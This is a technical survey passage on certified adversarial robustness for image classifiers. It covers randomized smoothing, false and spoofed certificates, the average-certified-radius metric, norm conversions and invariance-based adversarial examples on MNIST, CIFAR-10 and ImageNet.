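The base and smoothed classifiers can behave very differently. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ImageNet network trained without noise was right on only 0.4% of images after smoothing with σ at 0.5. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ at 0.25 has an L2 length of about 97, roughly a hundred times the largest radius in the table. Researchers therefore train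 the base network on noisy images or remove most of the noise before classifying.

A real system cannot compute even g exactly, because it can only sample the votes. For everyday predictions, Cohen and colleagues sample fewer votes, and the system abstains when the top class's lead is too small to be sure it is the winner. With σ at 0.25 on ImageNet, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the abstentions at 100 copies were on images that g gets wrong anyway, so they lowered accuracy only a little.

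An attacker can make abstentions much more common, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, a move of 0.2, well inside the certified radius of 0.32, could leave the right class with 68% of the votes. With 100 copies and α at 0.001, the winner of a two-way vote needs at least 67 votes, so the system would abstain about a third of the time. Near the edge of the radius, it would almost always abstain. By theorem, certified accuracy is a lower bound on g's accuracy under attack, but a system that samples its votes can fall below that bound by abstaining.

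### What the error probability means

With α at 0.001, each attempt to certify an input has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, so a million attempts could produce up to 1,000 false certificates on average. The real number is probably lower, because a bound that is slightly too high often still gives a radius at which g is robust. Because there is some chance that a certificate is false, Cullen and colleagues class smoothing as a high-probability method, unlike interval and linear bounds.

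The 0.1% is a share of attempts and not of the certificates issued. Suppose g is robust at the chosen radius on only 10,000 of the million inputs. The other 990,000 could still yield up to 990 false certificates, about one in eleven of all those issued. An attacker who can resubmit an input and get fresh noise each time also gets a new chance at a false certificate each time. (The stated probability also leaves out rounding, which can make smoothing certificates false in another way.)

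False certificates hardly affect benchmark figures. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy because a few of the certificates they count may be false, and they give a formula to correct for this. For a score of 60% on 500 images, the formula gives a lower bound of 59.4% with 95% confidence.

The choice of test images matters more. Certifying an image this way takes so much computation that researchers often certify only a few hundred, and Cohen and colleagues used 500 from ImageNet. With 500 images, a certified accuracy of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 percentage points either way.

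### ImageNet figures and what they cost

The largest gains since 2019 have come from removing the noise before classifying the image. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model, a network trained to recover images from noise, in front of an ordinary classifier, without retraining either. They run the diffusion model for one step instead of the usual hundreds, which takes less computing and gives higher accuracy.

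Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise and so produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that makes this mismatch worse and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives L2 certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the same classifier's clean accuracy in brackets. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

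| Result | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Test images | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 1,000 | ±2.8 points |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 100 | ±8.6 points |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 100 images, which is too few to show that their 74% at radius 0.5 is better than the 71.1% of Carlini and colleagues, although they describe their result as the new state of the art. When they reran the older method with a retrained classifier, it reached 68%, six images fewer than their new method.

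Smoothing is still far ahead of deterministic certificates on this dataset. At radius 1, the best deterministic figure above is LipNeXt's 22.4%.

One drawback of smoothing is lower accuracy on clean images. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used gets 88.6% of ImageNet images right without smoothing. Its smoothed versions get 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% right at noise levels (σ) of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Larger radii need more noise, so a network certified at a large radius usually makes more mistakes on clean images.

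Certification also takes a lot of computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and Lin and colleagues report 123.5 seconds on a newer card with a different network. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds to denoise and classify one noisy image, so 10,000 copies take about four hours. The copies are independent, so many processors can share the work. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a method that stops sampling once it has enough evidence takes 24.9 seconds and certifies as many images as the full procedure.

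Other shortcuts lose the guarantee. Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, trained a second network to predict the vote counts. Its predictions led to overestimates of the radius on about a fifth of CIFAR-10 test images, by roughly 30% on average.

Lin and colleagues sample from a linear approximation of the network instead of running the network itself on noisy inputs. They report 58.2% at radius 0.5 in 10.8 seconds per image, but their confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the error of the approximation. At radius zero, their method gives 67.0% for a network trained without noise, while counting real votes gives 0.4%. The approximation almost certainly describes a different smoothed classifier, so the 58.2% is an estimate and not a certified accuracy. *RRISE* (2026) also predicts the radius with a second network, but adds a calibration step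 meant to keep the radii conservative. It notes that standard certification still needs computationally heavy sampling for every input.

Noise also affects some classes more than others. Suppose one class occupies a strip 0.6 wide, with another class on both sides. With σ at 0.25, the strip's class gets 77% of the votes for an input in the middle of the strip. With σ at 0.5, it gets only 45%, and because its share is highest in the middle, the smoothed classifier never returns that class. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses this effect in higher dimensions, where the certified radius at first grows with the noise and then falls to zero as the class's region vanishes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that such shrinkage makes accuracy unequal across classes, and a single clean accuracy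 figure does not show which classes lose accuracy.

### The average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often summarize a network by its average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set, with inputs the smoothed classifier gets wrong counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field should stop using ACR. Of the 13 papers it reviewed from leading conferences, seven claimed the best results based on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

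Their theoretical case depends on how fast the radius grows as the vote share nears 100%. With σ at 1 and 100,000 copies, raising an input's share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to its radius. Raising another input's share from 0% to 76% adds as much, though only this second change corrects a wrong answer.

They also prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach any ACR, given enough noisy copies of each input. This matters less in practice because, with ten equally common classes, σ at 0.5 and 100,000 copies, such a classifier would have an ACR of only about 0.19, well below those of the networks in the table that follows.

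The number of samples can reverse a ranking by ACR. Sun and colleagues compare the same-answer classifier with one that gets 90% of the votes right on every input, in a task with two equally common classes. The same-answer classifier has the higher ACR with 50 samples, the lower with 100, and the higher again with 200.

The experiments are stronger evidence. To raise ACR by neglecting difficult inputs, Sun and colleagues trained a network on noisy images, discarded the training images on which it did badly, and concentrated on the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.5, they discarded 20% of the training images and still got a higher ACR than CAT-RS, the earlier method with the best ACR.

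| Training method | ACR | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The network with the highest average certified radius (ACR) has the lowest accuracy of the three on clean images and the lowest certified accuracy at radius 0.25. At noise level σ = 1, Sun and colleagues discarded 42% of the training images and again beat the best earlier ACR. On ImageNet, their recipe achieved 85% to 97% of the best methods' gain over plain noise training.

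Sun and colleagues accept that the gains at large radii are real, but they object that ACR doesn't show which inputs the model handles worse in exchange. Their example is a face recogniser with a high ACR that never learns some difficult faces. There seems to be no published reply. Hedayatnia and colleagues, writing after the critique, still report ACR, though they also give certified accuracy at each radius.

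Sun and colleagues instead recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius when every paper uses the same number of samples and the same α. When these differ, they recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares, measured with many samples. Readers can then calculate the certified accuracy for fewer samples without running the network again. For their own CIFAR-10 network with σ at 1, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 36.5% with 100,000 samples and α at 0.001. With 100 samples and α at 0.01, an input needs a vote share of at least 81% to be certified at this radius, and the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. The size of this drop depends on the network, the data and the radius, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes, so no single correction works for every result.

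## Does a certificate show that the answer is right or the input untouched?

A certified radius, whichever method computes it, is a lower bound on the distance from the input to the nearest one that gets a different answer. It does not depend on whether the current answer is correct.

### The nearest change of class

Papers often describe the certified radius as the distance within which no adversarial example exists. Cullen and colleagues object that this is true only if the network classifies the input correctly. They prefer to speak of the nearest "class-flipping example", because the network may have misclassified the input, in which case the flip may correct the error.

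One paper states as a theorem that a certificate of any size can belong to a correct or an incorrect prediction. A certificate alone therefore does not show whether someone has attacked the input. The paper's example is a classifier that ignores its input and outputs one fixed class 75% of the time. Under randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25, that vote share gives every input a certified radius of about 0.17. On a test set with ten equally common classes, this classifier certifies every input and gets 90% of them wrong.

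Cullen and colleagues concede that the point may look obvious. It is a point of logic, and it does not settle whether certified answers are right more often than uncertified ones. The experiments below show that they are in ordinary conditions.

Suppose, for example, that the input is a single number, and the true class is A below 8 and B above 8. The network has learned the wrong boundary and switches from A to B at 4. The table shows three inputs, all with true class A.

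| Case | Input | Network's answer | Distance to the nearest change of class | Answer beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and correct | 2 | A | 2 | Wrong |
| Clean but misclassified | 6 | B | 2 | Right |
| Altered by an attacker | 5.5, moved from 2 | B | 1.5 | Right |

A sound and complete certifier passes all three at radius 1. The certificate proves that no change of up to 1 will alter the answer, which is correct in the first case. In the other two the answer is wrong, so no such change will correct it. With more than two classes, the smallest change that alters a wrong answer might also lead to another wrong answer.

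### Why test papers hide the difference

Certified accuracy excludes certified mistakes. Researchers can identify these mistakes because they know the true classes of their test images, but a deployed system does not have that information. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, 620 inputs would pass the check, and the system could not pick out the 20 wrong answers among them. Cullen and colleagues say the academic setting presumes "oracle level knowledge" of the true class.

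Some definitions of a certified example require the true label. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a classifier that sorts text into toxic and safe. It calls an example certified if every score the classifier can reach within the ball lies on the correct side of the boundary. It then treats this as equivalent to the decision staying the same throughout the ball. But if the classifier calls a toxic text safe everywhere in the ball, the decision stays the same and the example still fails the definition. Once the classifier is in use, nobody has the label, so it is only possible to check whether the decision stays the same.

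By contrast, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines the certified radius from the top predicted class, without the true label.

### Certified mistakes on clean inputs

In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024), Franco, Lorenz and colleagues measured how often certified answers are wrong. They trained four small networks on ten classes of German traffic signs, certified the predictions for 4,800 test images without using the labels, and then checked which predictions were right.

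Their ordinary convolutional network (the standard design for images) classified 92.7% of the signs correctly. At an L-infinity radius of about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps in a pixel's value range, roughly 75% of all images were classified correctly and certified, and roughly 1% were misclassified and certified. Errors made up about 7% of all answers but only a little over 1% of the certified ones. The fully connected networks, an older and weaker design, classified about 50% of images correctly with a certificate and about 2% incorrectly with one, so around one in 26 certified answers was wrong.

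In their summary example, requiring a certificate reduces correct answers from 90% of images to 80% and wrong answers from 8% to 2%. A certificate is therefore evidence that an answer is right, as long as the images resemble the network's training images. But about one in 41 certified answers is still wrong, and the system withholds ten correct answers for every six wrong ones.

The link between certification and correctness is easiest to explain for Lipschitz checks and randomized smoothing. Their certified radii grow with the margin and the vote share, respectively, which both measure the network's confidence. Networks tend to be less confident where they are wrong, so certificates filter out many errors, but not the ones the network makes confidently.

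This kind of evidence weakens when conditions change. Franco and colleagues also measured how well the certified radius separates right answers from wrong ones. Their score is roughly the chance that a correctly classified image has a larger certified radius than a misclassified one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for their two convolutional networks, with accuracy in brackets.

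| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.7% (92.7%) | 87.7% (90.8%) |
| Rotated by up to 30 degrees | 69.0% (63.8%) | 77.2% (71.9%) |
| Rescaled by a factor between 0.1 and 1 | 50.9% (38.6%) | 54.4% (38.6%) |

On the rescaled signs, the radius hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Certificates are therefore least informative about correctness where users most need the information, since both networks are wrong more than 60% of the time on these signs.

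### Certificates for inputs that belong to no class

A traffic-sign network given a photograph of a frog still outputs a sign, and that answer can be certified. Franco and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, inputs far enough from the training data nearly always have certified answers. As all of an input's values are multiplied by a growing factor α, the ReLUs eventually stop switching on or off, and every class score becomes a linear function of α. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, one score grows fastest, and its margin over the others grows in proportion to α, which increases the distance to the nearest change of class. In their numerical check, the certified radius rose linearly with α.

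Franco and colleagues note that image pixels can't go that far, since their values stay between 0 and 1. They therefore tested real images from other collections, using networks trained on all 43 classes of traffic sign. For the three networks trained for robustness, a traffic sign had a larger certified radius than a CIFAR-10 photograph in about 55% to 60% of pairs, slightly better than chance.

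The fourth network was also trained on pieces of ImageNet photographs, a technique intended to lower a network's confidence on images unlike those it is meant to classify. On this network the ranking reversed, and the traffic sign had the larger radius in only about 19% of pairs. At the radius where 95% of the signs still had certificates, 99.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs had them too. The network's ordinary confidence score separated the two kinds of image almost perfectly, at 97.9%.

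Franco and colleagues take the reversal as confirmation of their theorem. This is doubtful because the theorem concerns inputs far outside the range of pixel values and the other three networks didn't show the effect. Franco and colleagues also suggest that the extra training made the network's answers more stable on out-of-distribution images, which fits the results better. A network can give the same answer across a large region of inputs even when its confidence in that answer is low.

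### Altered inputs with certificates of their own

Attackers can also aim for the third case in the number-line example. An ordinary attack stops as soon as the answer changes, which usually leaves the altered input close to a boundary, with a tiny certified radius. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) looked for altered images that lie well inside a wrong class. They allowed changes with a large Lp norm but kept them smooth and natural-looking. They call the certificates these images receive "spoofed".

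The less restricted version of the attack on randomized smoothing found a misclassified altered copy of every test image on which the classifier did not abstain. The table compares the average certified L2 radii of the clean and altered images.

| Noise level σ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, altered | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | not tested | not tested |
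| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images have a larger average radius than the unaltered ones at every noise level, so anyone who put more trust in larger radii would have preferred the attacker's images. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general result, but on ImageNet it holds only at the lowest noise level, where the difference is 0.01. They tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

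Deterministic certificates can be attacked in the same way. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval bounds for an L-infinity radius of 8/255. On average, the networks were correct and certified on 28% to 29% of the clean images. For about 33% of the images, the attack produced a version that the network misclassified and certified. This count seems to include images that the networks already misclassified when clean, so the attack may have caused the error in less than 33% of images.

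The changes in that work were large. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) tested whether smaller, less visible changes would also work. They attacked three smoothed ImageNet classifiers: a single network, an ensemble of three, and DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. For each setting, they chose 100 images that the classifier had classified correctly and certified, and they limited the L2 length of the change to between 2 and 10.

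In one of their examples, the clean image has a certified radius of 0.40. The older attack needed a change of length 13.28 to get a wrong answer with a radius of 1.14. Their attack got a wrong answer with a radius of 1.23 from a change of length 4. That is the largest radius possible with 1,000 noisy copies and σ at 0.5, so evidently every copy of the altered image got the same wrong label. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 4 moves each value by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

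Vo and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100% against the ensemble with σ at 0.25 for an attack that aims for any wrong class. However, they count abstentions as successes, because their formula includes every altered image that is no longer certified as its original class. The targeted attack is a cleaner test, since it succeeds only if the classifier certifies the image as a class chosen beforehand. Its success rate was over 80% against the same ensemble, compared with just over 20% for the older attack.

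More noise made targeted attacks much harder. In a smaller run on 20 images at σ = 0.5, the attack on the ensemble succeeded on 30% of the images with changes of length 10 and on none with changes of length 2. DensePure resisted the attacks best of the three defences, but untargeted attacks on it at σ = 0.25 still succeeded at rates from about 30% to 100%, depending on the size of the change.

Vo and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but their evidence for that is weaker. They showed people pairs of altered images, one from their attack and one from an older attack, and 58% to 74% of the choices favoured theirs as the more natural. This shows that their images look more natural than the older ones, but the study didn't test whether people could tell an altered image from an untouched one.

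### The theorem still holds

Both papers' titles mention breaking certified defences, but both papers say that the certificates remain correct. Each altered image lies outside the ball certified around its original, and the network gives a single answer throughout the ball certified around the altered image.

Suppose a clean input has a certificate at radius r₁ and an altered version has a certificate for a different class at radius r₂. The attacker must have moved the input by at least r₁ + r₂, because otherwise the two certified balls would overlap and the network would have to give two answers to the same input. In the example from Vo and colleagues, the sum is 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63, and the change had length 4.

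Smaller changes can suffice if the attacker accepts a smaller certified radius. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) altered CIFAR-10 images so that they were misclassified but still certified, at a median distance about 56% beyond the original's certified radius. By the same argument, a misclassified image at that distance can have a certified radius at most 56% as large as the original's.

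What fails in these experiments is the inference from "certified" to "correct" or "untouched".

### What refusing uncertified inputs achieves

Mangal and colleagues reply that certificates still protect a system that rejects every uncertified input. If the attacker can move an input by at most the certified radius r, an accepted input gets the same answer as the original input, even if the original had no certificate.

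Their theorem concludes that an accepted input "is not an adversarial example". This is correct in the sense they define, which is that the attacker did not change the network's answer, but it is easy to read more into the wording. The attacker may still have altered the input without effect, and if the network misclassified the original, the system accepts the same mistake.

If the network classifies a clean input correctly and certifies it at radius r, an attacker must move it by more than 2r to get a wrong answer past the check. Otherwise, the certified balls around the original and altered inputs would meet, and both inputs would have to receive the same label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses this argument to turn a robust classifier into a detector. Suppose a system uses the largest CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues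 and refuses every input that fails the check at L2 radius 36/255. On the 81.7% of test images that count towards the network's certified accuracy, an attacker limited to 72/255 can cause a refusal but not a wrong answer.

Tramèr notes that a detector built this way answers correctly on clean inputs only as often as the classifier is certifiably robust. The network in the example is right on 92.7% of clean images, so the system would refuse ordinary users an answer on 11% of clean images even though the network classifies those images correctly.

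### When the attacker has no bound

The reply depends entirely on the limit r. The theorem of Mangal and colleagues does not apply beyond r, and for correctly classified and certified originals the protection ends at 2r. Ghiasi and Vo designed their altered images for the region outside this protection. In the example from Vo and colleagues, the original had a radius of 0.40 and the altered image had the largest radius the procedure can give, so any radius threshold that accepts the original also accepts the altered image.

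Requiring a larger certified radius can sometimes stop an attacker. On ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, the images that Ghiasi and colleagues altered had smaller radii on average than clean ones, so a strict threshold would have rejected more of them. Cullen and colleagues say that small radii might serve as a warning sign, but they call this a heuristic with no theory behind it, and the CIFAR-10 results show how it can mislead.

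An attacker can also do damage by making the network abstain. In experiments by Vo and colleagues at σ = 0.5, the single network abstained on 84% of the images after targeted changes of length 2. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a certifier offers at present. But many clean inputs also lack certificates, so a missing certificate is only a reason to look closer.

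Franco and colleagues recommend adding a separate detector for foreign inputs. The confidence scores above suggest that this can work well for photographs that reach a traffic-sign network by accident. Deliberate alterations are harder to detect. Tramèr proves that a detector that handles alterations up to distance d can be turned into a classifier that handles them up to d/2. Suppose the detector classifies a clean input correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version within d. If it rejects an input altered by at most d/2, the classifier searches within d/2 of that input for one that the detector accepts, and returns its class. The search always succeeds because the clean input is in range, and the class is correct because any input it finds lies within d of the clean one.

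This classifier would take far too much computation to use, but it provides a way to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. A detector that reliably handled changes of length 4 on ImageNet would imply a classifier robust at radius 2, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet results above. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, and later attacks broke many of these detectors completely.

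## How small is a certified ball, and is a larger one better?

All of these protections stop at the certified radius or at twice that radius, so their value depends on how much an attacker can change the input within that distance. For photographs, an attacker can usually change very little.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

An L2 certificate of radius r covers every change to the input whose L2 length is at most r. If an attacker moves each of the input's d values by s, the change has length √(d·s²) = s√d, which is within r only if s is at most r/√d. The certificate therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of r/√d and no larger.

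A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. An L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L-infinity radius of 0.009, or about 2.3 of the 255 steps in a value's range. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same L2 radius guarantees about a third of a step, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. Raising every value by one step, a change nobody would notice, has an L2 length of 1.52, which is well outside the ball. An attacker who stays inside the ball can change about 11% of the values by one step each.

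Cullen and colleagues prove a theorem on converting certificates between norms. The general rule rests on two inequalities. For a change δ and two norms with p smaller than q,

‖δ‖q ≤ ‖δ‖p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) × ‖δ‖q,

where 1/q counts as zero for L-infinity. The left side is an equality when only one value changes, and the right side is an equality when all values change by the same amount. So an Lp certificate of radius r guarantees an Lq radius of r divided by d^(1/p − 1/q), whereas an Lq certificate of radius r guarantees the same r in Lp. For CIFAR-10 this gives the following radii.

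| Certificate | Guaranteed in L1 | Guaranteed in L2 | Guaranteed in L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, radius 4 | 4 | 0.072 | 0.0013 (0.33 steps) |
| L2, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009 (2.3 steps) |
| L-infinity, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 (8 steps) |

*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) uses the conversion to compare an earlier L1 certificate of radius 4 with its own L2 certificates of radius 36/255, or 0.141. The L1 radius is numerically 28 times as large, but it guarantees an L2 radius only about half as large as the paper's own.

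In the other direction, an L-infinity certificate can be correctly restated as an L2 certificate with the same radius, but the L2 version leaves out nearly everything the original covers. The L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74, because every value can change by 8/255 at once. The largest L2 ball that fits inside it has a radius of only 8/255, or about 0.031.

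### The L2 size of visible changes

The L2 distance between two images has little to do with how different they look. For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 image has two plain halves, with the right half lighter by 0.2, a fifth of the full range. Shifting the image by one pixel moves the edge between the halves across one column. That column has 32 pixels, or 96 values, so the shift has an L2 length of 0.2 × √96, or about 1.96. The shifted copy would be within 36/255 (about 0.14) of the original only if the two halves differed by less than four steps out of 255.

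The table compares several changes with an L2 radius of 0.5. The example in the last row comes from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), in which a pasted pineapple covers the bird in an ImageNet photograph.

| Change to a colour image | L2 length | Multiple of radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One white pixel turned black | 1.73 | 3.5 |
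| A white patch of 5 by 5 pixels turned black | 8.66 | 17 |
| The edge turned by 5 degrees, 32 by 32 pixels | about 1.5 | 3 |
| The edge shifted by one pixel, 32 by 32 pixels | 1.96 | 3.9 |
| The edge shifted by one pixel, 224 by 224 pixels | 5.18 | 10 |
| A goldfinch replaced with a pineapple | 19 | 38 |

Real photographs have many edges, often with more contrast. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set and measured how far each copy lay from its original in L1, L2 and L-infinity. None of the copies fell within the limits of the usual threat models. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) likewise notes that a slightly rotated or shifted image can look the same to a person but be far from the original in an Lp norm. Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*,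 plotted the effect for a shifted MNIST digit. The mismatch is extreme for such digits in L-infinity, because moving a white stroke on a black background by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 1. No L-infinity ball around the original with a radius below 1 contains the shifted digit.

### What happens when the radius grows

A larger certified ball isn't always better, because the right answer changes within a large enough ball. A network certified on that ball gives the same answer throughout, so it must be wrong on some inputs.

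The clearest case is an L-infinity radius of 0.5 with pixel values between 0 and 1. Every value can then move to 0.5, which turns any image into the same uniform grey. Every image certified at this radius must therefore get the class the network gives to grey. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so certified accuracy on it cannot exceed 10%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, similarly notes that an attack with no size limit should always succeed, because it can at least turn the input into a real example of another class. If such an attack fails, it must contain a mistake.

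Tramèr and colleagues showed that the problem arises at distances well below the one that can turn every image grey. They looked for small changes that turn an image into a different digit without changing the network's output, and called the results invariance-based adversarial examples. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program searched the training set for the digit of another class that could be brought closest to the original by a small rotation or shift. It then altered the original towards that digit within the allowed distance. One of the researchers also made 50 examples by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

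Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a class other than the original. All the labellers gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% did on the other two.

| L-infinity radius | Made by | Share of digits whose class changed for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
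| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

They then tested another group's network, which had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, much as its certificates required. It agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of those digits (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the 50 handmade digits, about the rate expected from guessing.

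The proof is correct, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge. But the 87% is a lower bound on accuracy under attack only if every image within the radius has the same true class as the original. A person using an image editor was able to change the true class of most of the digits while staying within that radius.

Defended networks without certificates had the same weakness. The 0.4 attack produced 37 digits whose class had changed, and an ordinary undefended network gave the new class for 51% of them. Binary-ABS, a defence built to resist L-infinity and other changes, gave the new class for 8%. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against L-infinity attacks of different sizes, and the larger the training radius, the less often the networks agreed with people on the altered digits. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but networks trained this way for large radii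 still did worse than the undefended one.

### The trade-off argument

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of radius avoids the problem. They call a distance measure aligned with a task if, for every input, all inputs of the same class are closer than any input of another class. Lp norms are not aligned with vision. In one of their examples, altering 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, and this change has an L2 length of at most √20, or about 4.5. Shifting a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall sideways by one pixel leaves the digit the same, but it turns 20 pixels off and 20 others on, which gives it a larger L2 length of √40, or about 6.3.

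Let ε* be the distance from an input to the nearest input of a different true class. If the norm is misaligned there, some input of the same class lies farther away than ε*. A network certified only to a radius below ε* may still misclassify that same-class input, because the certificate doesn't cover it. Certifying the network beyond ε* forces it to misclassify the nearest input of the other class. Researchers can't easily switch to an aligned distance measure either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, since a nearest-neighbour rule that used it would make no mistakes.

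If the certified radius is larger than ε*, a certificate for a correct answer guarantees an error somewhere in the ball. If it is smaller, the argument shows only that the certificate doesn't ensure correct answers outside the ball, where the network may still be right for other reasons. Tramèr and colleagues report that even networks trained for L-infinity radii under 0.1 did worse than the undefended network on their altered digits. This is evidence about a training method on one small set of digits, not proof that small certificates cause harm in general.

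They chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii. They expect the trade-off on photographs too, once networks become robust enough for it to matter, but current L2 radii on ImageNet are far too small. The pineapple, for example, is 19 times as far from the original as the edge of a ball of radius 1.

### How far apart real classes are

Cullen and colleagues remark that a radius of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know how far apart the data lie. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures these distances in L-infinity for four image collections. For each training image, it finds the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances in each collection and half of it, the largest radius at which no two balls around images of different classes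 overlap.

| Collection | Usual radius, according to Yang and colleagues | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet also has a few. Apart from these, the classes are farther apart than the usual radii require. Yang and colleagues use this to argue that robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle. Their proof describes a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. A natural image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the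 others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

This classifier requires knowledge of every possible member of each class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a finite collection show only that close pairs are rare, not that the underlying classes are separated. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to other images of its own class. A classifier that learns from examples can therefore make mistakes even when the classes are separated.

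The reply answers the claim that natural images of different classes are too close together for a robust classifier to be accurate on them, but it does not answer Tramèr and colleagues, whose altered digits are not natural images. MNIST images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart in L-infinity distance, so balls of radius 0.3 around them, which together reach only 0.6, do not overlap. Yet at that same radius, people saw a new digit in 21% to 26% of the altered images. The true class can change within a ball even when the images in the dataset are well separated. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and the dataset leaves out many shapes that people would read as digits.

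Some evidence suggests the same effect occurs on photographs at the usual radius. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with an empirical robust accuracy of 73.71% at L-infinity radius 8/255. They showed three people and GPT-4, a language model that can classify images, the 2,629 altered images that the network misclassified. An altered image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, about 7% of the whole test set, counted as invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

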